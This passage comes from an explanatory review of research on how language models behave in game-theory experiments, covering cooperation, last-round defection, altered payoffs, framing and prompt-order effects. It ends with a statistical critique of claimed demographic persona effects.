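| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

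Each of the four standard models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But higher contributions did not reliably lead to higher joint payoffs, even though all seven players were the same model. GPT-4o earned the most, although it contributed the least of the standard models. On its contributions alone, o3-mini at high effort would have averaged about 47.5, but it got 37, less than if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. Fines are probably the reason, since each one costs the sender 1 token and the target 3. Every model rewarded more than it fined, unlike people in the 2006 experiment, who fined more than they rewarded.

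Testing models in groups of identical copies may also make the cooperative ones look more cooperative than they would be in mixed groups. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 23 models in 276 pairings across four games and reported more cooperation between similar models.

### Which comparisons isolate reasoning

The reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested all come from OpenAI, while their standard models come from three companies, so their comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of the developer's other choices. The next table sorts comparisons that separate such effects better by what differs between the two sides. The "ten games" rows come from Affonso's pool of repeated social dilemmas.

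| What differs | Models and game | Cooperation, less to more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode only | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public goods | 99% → 93% |
| Thinking mode only | Claude Haiku 4.5, ten games | 39.8% → 39.3% |
| Thinking mode only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten games | 28.5% → 26.5% |
| Number of written steps only | GPT-4o, public goods | 96% → 33% |
| Training after a shared base | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, public goods | 23% → 0% |
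| Training after a shared base | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, ten games | 31.0% → 36.6% |
| Training, possibly also data and size | GPT-4o and o1, public goods | 96% → 20% |
| Training, possibly also data and size | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking, public goods | 100% → 2% |

Turning on thinking mode changes cooperation by at most six points. This comparison isolates the effect of thinking time, not reasoning training, because the developer trained the same model for both modes. Comparing the two DeepSeek models comes closest to isolating the effect of the training, but cooperation changes in opposite directions in the two studies. o1 cooperates much less than GPT-4o, but the two models may also differ in ways other than reasoning training.

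GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado had it write out 15 reasoning steps before choosing. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again also cut cooperation sharply. So thinking can change a model's choice substantially without new training. It doesn't always lead to defection, since o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

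Li and Shirado's claim that reasoning reduces cooperation therefore looks too broad. It holds for OpenAI and Google models from 2024 and early 2025 in bare one-round games. The differences in Affonso's data may be small because the standard models also wrote some reasoning each round.

### Twenty-five models and a known last round

When players know which round is the last, defecting is best in that round because nobody can retaliate. In a ten-round game, if both players will defect in round ten whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium is to defect throughout.

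Equilibrium play can still be a bad way to earn points. Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects. One of the fixed opponents is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds the payoffs are:

| Player's policy against tit-for-tat | Own points | Tit-for-tat's points | Sum |
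|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Cooperates, then defects in round ten | 32 | 27 | 59 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Affonso's 25 models include ones that behave much like each of the three policies. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3% of cases in every round, which matches the equilibrium and would earn it less than half of what the other policies earn here. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating completely in the last round, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same after cooperating less in earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 59% of the time in both round nine and round ten. In the studies Affonso cites, people cooperate in 10–20% of last rounds, which is more than the two Gemini models and less than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

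A model does not have to be a reasoning model to spot the last round. GPT-4.1 is not one, and its cooperation fell from 47% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell from 61% to 32%, while its successor's did not fall.

Affonso's main finding is that average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The human figure is a loose benchmark because the models' rates pool ten different repeated games, including one about whether to visit a crowded bar, and opponents ranging from unconditional cooperators to unconditional defectors.

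The opponents also differed between models. Affonso tested nine frontier models only against fixed programs, with one trial per combination, while the other sixteen also played each other. This matters because most models reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent's cooperation and 4.5% after a defection, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the rates were 69% and 5%. But an opponent's cooperation preceded 72% of Opus's choices and only half of Haiku's. If both had met cooperation half the time, their rates after the first round would have been about 49% and 37%, a much smaller gap than the published 71.5% and 39.8%. (Some of the difference in opponents is Opus's own doing, since cooperating with tit-for-tat keeps it cooperative.)

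A fairer way to compare sizes is by how often models cooperate after an opponent has cooperated. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generation, the rate was 72% for the full model, 63% for Mini and 35% for Nano. In the GPT-5 generation, it was 10.5% for Mini and 2% for Nano. If the names reflect size, the larger models within each generation reciprocate more. In Teo's public goods games, larger Qwen models settled at slightly lower contributions. The two results are compatible, because a model that reciprocates more can still contribute less on average.

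Affonso also concludes that the models agree on strategic depth but differ on cooperation. The evidence for agreement on depth is weaker than it sounds, because one of the five games used to score it is called the 11–20 game but has different rules. In this version, both players get what they request only if their requests add up to 20 or less, which is impossible because each must request at least 11.

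### Resembling people

Similarity to people is an odd measure of good play, because people sometimes make choices that lower both their own payoff and the group's. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had three small open models play 121 one-round games that more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played in 2014. Each player always received 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The payoffs for a lone cooperator (S) and a lone defector (T) varied, so the set included Prisoner's Dilemmas, stag hunts and games in which cooperation is the dominant strategy.

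In the game with S = 6 and T = 9, a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does (10 against 9 if the other cooperates, 6 against 5 if the other defects), and cooperation is also best for the pair. But a cooperator who meets a defector earns less than the defector, 6 against 9. In the festival experiment, 30% of the players were classed as "envious", meaning that they cooperated only when S was at least as large as T, so they would defect here. A model that always cooperated in this game would therefore score lower on similarity to human play, even though cooperating is the best choice.

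Llama 3.1 8B reproduced this pattern, cooperating more where S was at least T and less where T exceeded 10. Qwen 2.5 7B stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. Their average cooperation rates, 40% for Llama and 57% for Qwen, are about equally far from the human average of 48%, so their difference is visible only when the results are compared game by game. Mistral 7B cooperated in 72% of games, mainly where mutual cooperation offered the highest payoff.

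Llama's resemblance to people depends heavily on how the researchers got its answers. When they asked for the choice directly, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they guided the model through reasoning steps, had Qwen discard illogical answers, and had Qwen read the choice from the rest. A procedure with that many adjustable parts can end up fitted to the data it is meant to match. Cera Palatsi and colleagues registered predictions for games that nobody has played yet, and checking those predictions would be a better test.

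Models have more difficulty matching human behaviour in long games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people over 100 rounds. The models generally cooperated more than people. They cooperated slightly less with a fixed opponent than with changing opponents, while people cooperated more with a fixed opponent, who could reciprocate. The comparison is descriptive because the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical tests the researchers considered.

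### Is low cooperation a failure?

Li and Shirado never tell the model what the points are for, and their prompts add that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction are all uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal to see what the models would do without one. Experimenters don't tell human subjects what to value either, but they pay them, and people have their own views about money and strangers. A model has no use for points, so it has to infer what the user wants, and both "earn as much as you can" and "do what is best for everyone" are sensible readings.

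Li and Shirado's results suggest that reasoning changes this guess. In their dictator game, one player divides 100 points with a passive partner. The reasoning version of DeepSeek gave 28 points, compared with 49 for the non-reasoning version, and Claude's gave 32, compared with 41. A different view of the goal can explain this drop, but better strategic reasoning can't, because the partner makes no moves to anticipate and keeping everything is obviously best for oneself. In one of GPT-4o's written chains of reasoning, the final step was to ensure self-interest, which the prompt had not asked for.

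A model may also contribute a lot because of a mistake in its reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote Llama 3.3 70B, which gave all 20 tokens to raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This main argument is wrong, because in a group of seven each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Llama also cited possible rewards from the other players, which could have made up the difference.

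Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning can work against "social intelligence", by which they mean making decisions that optimise outcomes through interaction with others. This seems an unfair judgement of o1's choices in the one-round games. Its contribution could not have influenced anyone, so keeping the points was the best choice for a player trying to maximise its own points.

The criticism is stronger in the ten-round game. Contributing 100 points there loses the player 50, and every extra contribution by someone else brings the player 50. A player therefore gains by contributing if this leads the others to make more than one extra contribution in later rounds. GPT-4o did respond to its partners, contributing less over time when they were o1. Free-riding on such partners reduces what they contribute later, and o1 may have underestimated this loss, though the models learned only as they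 played that the game would continue.

Researchers could separate a model's goal from its skill by running it under three instructions (maximise your own points, maximise the group's points, or choose as most people would) and scoring each run against the instruction given. Akata and colleagues added explicit goals to GPT-4's prompt as a robustness check, and its play remained unforgiving. Affonso registered conditions with different stated goals but did not run them at scale.

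## Changing the payoffs, names and stories of known games

Most of the games discussed so far are famous, and their published answers are probably in the models' training text. A model that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have compared the payoffs, or it may have recognised the game and repeated the published answer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that in familiar games models retrieve and recombine what they have read instead of working out the solution from the payoffs. Both methods lead to the same choice in the standard game, so researchers have to change the game to find out which one a model is using.

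*TMGBench* (2024) warned early on that classic games had probably leaked into the training data, and used all 144 types of two-by-two game with newly written stories. A simpler precaution is to hide the game's identity, as *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* did by never naming the game to the models and leaving out the prison story. That may not be enough, because the pattern of payoffs can also reveal which game it is. But recognising a game does not necessarily mean copying its answer. When Bin Tareaf asked small open models to name the experiment from its instructions, their success did not predict how they played.

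### A Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation pays

A more direct test changes the payoffs so that the published answer is wrong. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, built four games from the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and another rearranges the same numbers so that cooperation is the dominant strategy. The table gives the player's own payoff.

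| Game and choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | 10 | 3 |
| Altered game: cooperate | 10 | 3 |
| Altered game: defect | 5 | 2 |

In the altered game, cooperating yields 10 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 2, depending on the other player's move. A player who compares these payoffs will cooperate, but one who relies on remembering that "defection is dominant" will defect and get less.

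GPT-3.5 often gave the first answer. In one reply it listed all four payoffs correctly, then chose to defect on the grounds that 2 points was more than 3. The conclusion looks memorised, with an argument added to support it, though bad arithmetic alone could also explain the reply.

Defecting in the original Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperating in the altered game is evidence that a model computes its choice from the payoffs. Cooperating in the altered game is not enough by itself, because a model that always cooperates would do the same. GPT-4 usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always cooperated in the altered game.

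Even this pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-4 tended to choose the action that could earn 10 in all four games. The other two games were a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation earns 10, and snowdrift (another name for Chicken), where defecting alone earns 10. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the first and defected in the second. A two-by-two game in which the player has a dominant action can't distinguish this shortcut from strategic reasoning, because the dominant action always includes the player's largest payoff. A better test would be a game in which the opponent's dominant action prevents the player from earning the largest payoff.

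### From a dilemma to a stag hunt

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested eight model variants from 2024 and 2025 in matches of 16 rounds. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 4 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 1. The altered version is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation pays 6 each and a lone defector gets 4. They also renamed the moves, from C and D to S and H (for stag and hare) or the reverse.

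The captions of two of their results tables appear to be swapped. One table lists 96 points for each player under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, but two players together can earn at most 128 in that game. The table below corrects this and shows average points per match between two copies of a model with the basic prompt. Constant mutual defection would earn 32 points in every column.

| | Dilemma, C/D | Dilemma, S/H | Stag hunt, C/D | Stag hunt, S/H |
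|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking off and on), Llama 3.3 70B (each) | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |

The four variants in the first row cooperated in all 16 rounds of both games, which scores 64 in the dilemma and 96 in the stag hunt. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that these models held up best and that their scores of 96 show sensitivity to the new incentives. But the scores differ only because the payoffs changed, and identical choices can't show that a model recomputed its strategy. Cooperating in the dilemma was still defensible, since the prompt did not say how many rounds there would be.

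Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking gives better evidence of responding to the payoffs, although the paper describes it as unstable. It defected throughout in the dilemma and often cooperated in the stag hunt. Its stag hunt average combines matches that reached full cooperation with matches that stayed near mutual defection. Judging from the averages, each pairing played only about five matches, so one match can move an average by more than ten points.

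DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected in both games. It could have carried a remembered answer over to the stag hunt, but it could also have been playing cautiously, because defection has the higher worst-case payoff there too.

The models' weaknesses show more clearly against fixed opponents, one of which alternated between cooperating and defecting. In the dilemma, constant defection earns 64 points against this program, but the models averaged between 52 and 63. In the stag hunt with the original move names, matching the program's moves earns 64, but all eight variants averaged between 44 and 52, less than the 56 they would have earned by cooperating in every round.

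In rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes when paper meets rock. This changes the equilibrium from one-third each to 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, the mix at which each of the opponent's moves earns the same on average. Many models stayed close to one-third each, as a player recalling the standard game would. An opponent who always chose paper would win two-thirds of a point per round against an even mix. The correct mix is counterintuitive because it favours scissors, the one move whose payoffs did not change. A model that shifted towards paper would have responded to the new payoffs but still have the wrong answer.

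### Remembered thresholds

Bin Tareaf's bargaining test shows that models may do something other than recall or compute an answer. Each of the 12 models faced nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, in two versions of the game. Refusing an offer paid nothing in the standard version and 40 points in the other.

Qwen3 32B had no clear threshold in the standard game. In the altered game, where refusing earned 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and above. People typically start refusing at about a third of the total, so the model seems to have used the human threshold from the literature instead of the 40 points the payoffs required. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points in the altered game, which is neither how people play nor a sensible response to the payoffs. An experimenter who recorded only the average refusal rate would see these two failures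 as different degrees of the same one.

### Randomly generated matrices

Another way to rule out recall is to generate games that nobody has published. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used payoff matrices filled with random whole numbers from −9 to 9. Each game was zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to give equilibrium probabilities for both players in a fixed data format.

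They scored each answer by its exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to a best response. If p and q are the two mixed strategies and A is the row player's payoff matrix, this is

$$\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j$$

They divided it by twice the range of payoffs and counted anything below 0.10 as a success. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, which scores 0. If both choose heads 60% of the time, the score is exactly 0.10, which does not count as a success.

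The table gives success rates in percent on 50 games of each size. The language models had four attempts per game, and the best one counted. Maximin is the worst-case rule described earlier, which a program applied to both players.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown three solved games | 10 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Equal probabilities for all actions | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
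| Maximin | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on solved games | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |

Nie and colleagues say that the untrained model was perfect on textbook games, and attribute the drop to a loss of familiar cues. They give no table or number of games for the perfect score, and the two tasks differ in more than familiarity. Naming the equilibrium action in a Prisoner's Dilemma is much easier than calculating probabilities for two players and printing them in a strict format. The format alone can make a score very low. The larger Qwen3-32B never scored above 4%, but only 8% of its answers were readable. A cleaner test would present the same matrix in the same format, with and without the game's name.

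Maximin, a rule that considers only worst cases, also outperformed Qwen3.5-9B outside the textbook games. On two-by-two matrices, it succeeded twice as often with one answer as the model did with four. The model could not reliably apply any knowledge it has of famous games to four arbitrary numbers in this format.

The trained model had seen solutions only to two-by-two and three-by-three games, so it could not have solved larger ones by recall alone. Nie and colleagues also hid three-by-three games inside twelve-by-twelve matrices by adding actions that no sensible player would use. The model solved 95% of these, compared with about 1% of ordinary twelve-by-twelve games. When the added payoffs were random, so that the small game no longer determined the answer, it solved 6%. The model had apparently learned to discard bad actions, which is part of computing an equilibrium.

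### The same payoffs with a different story

Framing experiments keep a game's payoffs fixed and change how the game is described. Lorè and Heydari paired each of their four games with five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered every combination 300 times, without explaining their choices.

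Lorè and Heydari then measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices when it left out a given game or story. For GPT-3.5, the average story mattered about three times as much as the average game, and for GPT-4 the ratio was reversed. For Llama 2, the two mattered about equally. The importance scores add up to 0.88 for GPT-4 but only 0.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction. GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the game or story, so describing it as driven by context overstates the effect.

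The story about friends had the largest effect overall. With that story, GPT-4 cooperated in all four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lorè and Heydari treat dependence on the story as a flaw because they think behaviour should stay the same if the incentives do. That is too strict, since a story can also help a player predict what the other side will do. Whether that prediction should change the player's choice depends on the game.

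| Game | Cooperating earns more if the other cooperates | Effect of expecting a more cooperative opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | never | none |
| Snowdrift | less than 1/6 of the time | less cooperation |
| Stag hunt | more than 1/6 of the time | more cooperation |
| Altered dilemma | always | none |

The friends story therefore gives a player who wants points a good reason to cooperate in the stag hunt but to defect in snowdrift, where defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points instead of 5. GPT-4 cooperated in both games, so a better forecast of the opponent's move can't explain its choices.

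If a story gives the player something other than points to care about, cooperation is a reasonable response. When asked to explain itself, GPT-4 said its aim among friends was to benefit the friendship, whose value would "carry weight beyond this interaction". In the business story, it said the aim was profit. An experimenter who wants to test reasoning about payoffs should state the same goal in every story.

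People also respond to such cues. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which players chose differently when the game was presented as a Wall Street venture rather than a community endeavour. A model that ignored the story completely would follow the theory more closely but behave less like people, so the right standard depends on whether researchers want a good player or a substitute for human subjects.

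More recent models also respond to what a description implies about the opponent. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Telling a model that it was playing against itself affected its cooperation, but only because this implied that the two players would choose similarly. Models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were expected to match their own. If two players are certain to choose alike in Lorè and Heydari's dilemma, they can only get 5 each or 3 each. Theorists disagree on whether this justifies cooperating, but the models were responding to relevant information and not just to the word "yourself".

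### Order, labels and layout

Some changes carry no information about the game, so responding to them is an error. Bin Tareaf separated these changes of form from changes of content by altering one feature of the prompt at a time. Changes of form, such as listing the options in the opposite order or presenting the history as prose, significantly shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes of content, such as calling the actions "acting fairly" and "exploiting", shifted it in 56 of 111. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also reports that moral and risk-related wordings of one Prisoner's Dilemma changed how much models cooperated.

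The models were therefore sensitive mostly to content, but some changes in form had large effects. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 94% to about 54%. Each altered condition had only ten runs, so smaller effects of form may have gone unnoticed.

The order of options can also mislead researchers about why models agree. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, pairs drawn from a group of 24 players tried to say the same name from a list of ten. Several models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list, as if they had memorised the experiment. When each player got the list in its own random order, the groups took longer but still usually settled on a common name, showing an ability to coordinate that the shared order had hidden.

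The layout of payoffs matters too. Affonso wrote the payoffs as rules in text rather than in a matrix because Akata and colleagues had found that text caused fewer format-related distortions.

The language of the prompt is harder to classify. Bin Tareaf, Lorè and Heydari, and Georgousis and colleagues all kept it fixed. Translation leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it may suggest that the other players come from a particular country, and people's bargaining behaviour varies between cultures. A change in the model's play after translation could therefore be partly reasonable, as could a change after the player is given a different identity. An experimenter could test this by stating in both languages who the opponents are.

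### How far to trust scores on standard games

A high score on a standard game doesn't show how the model reached its answer. This matters most for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the two-thirds guessing game, because their solutions appear in many texts. It matters less for the two-person guessing games and the matrices with uncertain payoffs, where reasoning models also did well.

Zhang and Sarkar provide the strongest evidence that recall does not fully explain how models play. They changed the 11–20 game so that the published solution was no longer optimal, and adapted it into a new five-player game, Ring 11–20. Three of their four models, all from 2026, still found the right move in most trials when told the opponent's level. Such models can evidently work out answers to unfamiliar games, but they may still rely on memory in familiar ones, where recall is quicker and usually correct.

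A low score on an altered game needs equally careful interpretation, because the altered game may be harder. Kader and Lee's models did badly when the target in the guessing game rose to four-thirds of the average, but so did people. A model can also fail because of the answer format or because it habitually makes the same choice. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the same model both versions in the same format, and by including a version in which the habitual choice loses.

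Sensitivity to order affects rankings even if no model has memorized anything. Swapping the order changed one model's cooperation by 58 points, which is more than many of the differences between models in the studies above. Unless an experimenter averages over both orders, a gap of that size between models may be due more to the prompt than to the models.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) generates new two-player card games with hidden information instead of using known games. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The resulting ranking predicted performance in other unfamiliar games, including a market and a negotiation, better than a ranking of general ability did. New games lack the decades of human results available for known ones, so researchers who want to compare models with people must also run the games with human players.

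## Giving the player a demographic identity

In their 22-model study, Jia and colleagues added demographic personas to the prompts and reported that these changed the models' depth of reasoning. For example, they reported that GPT-4o reasoned more deeply when given a female persona. Their published coefficients give these claims little support. Significant effects are only slightly more common than expected by chance, and none of those found with the ordinary prompts remains significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. Several claims in the paper's text also do not match its tables.

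### Ten characteristics at once

Jia and colleagues began each prompt by asking the model to imagine a person with a specified age, sex, education, marital status, urban or rural home, sexual orientation, disability, race, religion and political affiliation. They then asked it to consider such a person's risk preferences and decision-making, and gave the usual instructions for the game. According to the preprint, they assigned the characteristics at random, so with enough personas they can attribute a difference in play to a characteristic.

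The prompt does not make clear whose identity this is. Jia and colleagues describe it as the user's profile, but they only tell the model to imagine someone, and in the next line they tell it that it is an assistant helping to make a choice. A model could reasonably play as the person, advise the person or ignore the description. This matters for the paper's conclusions about fairness, because a model that gives a pensioner worse advice is treating a user unfairly, but a model that imitates a cautious pensioner on request is following instructions.

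For each model, they ran an ordinary least squares regression of depth on 22 yes-or-no indicators:

$$\tau_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{22}\beta_n D_{ni} + \varepsilon_i$$

D is 1 if the persona has trait n and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient β estimates how much that trait changes the depth of reasoning relative to the reference trait in the same group, with other traits held equal. The reference persona is a heterosexual, able-bodied Caucasian man aged 25 to 54. He has a mid-level education, has never married, lives in a city, is a lifelong Democrat, and is religious but neither Christian nor Jewish. The constant β₀ is his predicted depth of reasoning.

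### Which games, and how many observations

Neither version of the paper states which games enter these regressions or how many observations each one has. The coefficients suggest that the regressions do not cover all thirteen games. Adding the largest positive coefficients for o3-mini gives a predicted depth of at most 1.30 for any persona, but the model averaged 3.07 across the games without a persona. For GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt, the predicted depth is at least 3.87 for any persona, but the average without one was 1.63. Either a few lines of description greatly changed how both models played, which would be a much bigger finding than any the paper reports, or the regressions use only one or a few games.

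The stars marking significant coefficients allow a rough estimate of the number of observations, because the cut-offs for stars are slightly higher in small samples. One GPT-4o coefficient has a star although it is only 1.98 times its standard error, which requires at least about 100 observations. One coefficient for the 3-billion-parameter Granite model is 3.39 times its standard error but lacks the third star, which suggests no more than about 180 observations. This estimate assumes that all the regressions are the same size and that the stars are correct, although a few are wrong.

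Some predictions are also impossible. For a married persona with little schooling, DeepSeek-R1's coefficients give a depth of −0.16, although τ cannot be negative. A linear model is therefore a poor fit for τ, and its standard errors may be unreliable too.

### The headline effects

The table lists the five coefficients that are largest relative to their standard errors when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, along with GPT-4o's result for gender. The p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if the trait had no effect. It is calculated here from the printed figures, using a normal approximation.

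| Model and trait | Coefficient | Standard error | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3B, female | +0.190 | 0.056 | 3.39 | 0.0007 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, divorced | +0.531 | 0.161 | 3.30 | 0.001 |
| Claude 3 Opus, female | +0.146 | 0.047 | 3.11 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1, homosexual | +0.303 | 0.110 | 2.75 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.0, atheist | +0.220 | 0.083 | 2.65 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o, female | +0.274 | 0.126 | 2.17 | 0.03 |

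Jia and colleagues describe the gender effect as a consistent pattern in which "several large models" reason more deeply with a female persona, and they name GPT-4o, InternLM and Claude 3 Opus. The effect is significant in GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, but InternLM's coefficient is only 0.073, with a standard error of 0.123. The only other model with a significant effect is Granite 3B, one of the smallest in the study. Across all 22 models, the female coefficient is positive in 14 and negative in 8. If a coin toss decided each sign, at least 14 would be positive about 14% of the time.

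The effects would also change few choices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with sharp choices, where depth depends only on how often the model defects, GPT-4o's effect of +0.274 would raise defection from about 68% to 75%, or about two more defections in 30 replies. Claude's effect of +0.146 would also add about two.

### How many effects chance would produce

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect, and the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. If none of the 22 traits affects a particular model and the tests are independent, the chance that all 22 come out as not significant is 0.95²², or 32%, so there is a 68% chance that at least one trait will appear to matter. A researcher who reports only the significant traits will therefore have something to report for about two models in three, even if the persona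 has no effect on any model.

With 22 traits and 22 models, the study has 484 coefficients. The table compares the number of significant results with the number expected if no trait had any effect.

| | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients starred at the 5% level | 24.2 | 30 |
| Coefficients starred at the 1% level | 4.8 | 5 |
| Models with at least one starred trait | 14.9 | 13 |

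The table stars 30 coefficients but should star 33. The three missing stars belong to coefficients more than twice their standard errors in size: Christian in GPT-4o (+0.407, standard error 0.169), bisexual in InternLM (+0.438, 0.186) and widowed in the distilled Qwen 14B (−0.242, 0.108). If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least 30 significant coefficients about 14% of the time and at least 33 about 5% of the time. A few of the effects may therefore be real, but the count doesn't show which ones, and most of the starred coefficients are probably false positives.

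The tests are not independent, which makes the excess even less surprising. Homosexual, bisexual and asexual personas are all compared with the same heterosexual ones. If InternLM's heterosexual personas happened to get low estimates, all three coefficients would rise together, and all three are between 0.33 and 0.44. The same applies to Granite 8B's three coefficients for marital status, which are between −0.32 and −0.40. Dependence leaves the expected number of false alarms at 24 but makes them cluster, so totals well above or below 24 become more common.

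### Applying a correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the table below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For 484 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0001, and a coefficient must be at least about 3.9 times its standard error to pass. No coefficient passes, and the closest, Granite's for female personas, has a p-value about seven times the threshold.

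Bonferroni is strict, and a researcher looking for leads might accept some false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it selects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than the chosen limit times its rank divided by the number of tests. It selects that result and all those with smaller p-values. With a limit of 5%, the third-smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0003, but it is 0.002. No coefficient passes even with a limit of 20%.

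Correcting for fewer tests could also be justified if Jia and colleagues had decided in advance to study only gender, but the paper mentions no such plan. Choosing gender after seeing the results for ten groups of traits would bring back the multiple-comparisons problem. With gender alone, there would be 22 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0023. Granite would pass, Claude would narrowly pass, and GPT-4o, their most prominent example, would fail.

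A trait can have a real effect even if its coefficient is not significant after correction. GPT-4o's gender coefficient had to reach 0.49 to pass the full Bonferroni test, so the test would probably have missed a real effect of 0.2 or 0.3.

### Sexual orientation in the text and in the tables

Jia and colleagues write that homosexual and bisexual personas raise depth of reasoning in models such as GPT-4o and GLM-4, but significantly reduce it in Gemini 2.0 and Granite 3B. Their appendix gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

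| | Effect according to the text | Homosexual | Bisexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | raises depth | −0.262 (0.183) | −0.176 (0.190) |
| GLM-4 | raises depth | −0.035 (0.072) | −0.017 (0.077) |
| Gemini 2.0 | lowers depth | −0.057 (0.084) | −0.162 (0.089) |
| Granite 3B | lowers depth | −0.002 (0.080) | −0.122 (0.084) |

All eight coefficients are negative, and none is significant at the 5% level. The paper's text gives the wrong direction for GPT-4o and GLM-4. In their abstract, Jia and colleagues single out Gemini 2.0 for weaker reasoning when it is given a persona with a minority sexuality. The strongest evidence for this is the model's coefficient for bisexual personas, which has a p-value of about 0.07. Its coefficients for homosexual and asexual personas are close to zero.

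The preprint highlighted a different finding about sexual orientation, that Gemma reasons more deeply with heterosexual personas. Gemma's three coefficients are in that direction, but the largest is only 1.7 times its standard error. The published abstract no longer mentions this finding.

Some coefficients for sexual orientation are significant, but mostly in models that the text does not discuss in connection with orientation. The significant ones are positive for DeepSeek-R1 (homosexual), DeepSeek-V2.5 and V3 (bisexual) and InternLM (asexual), and negative for Granite 8B (homosexual) and the distilled Qwen 32B (bisexual). The direction of the effect is not consistent across models or identities.

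### Does step-by-step reasoning increase sensitivity?

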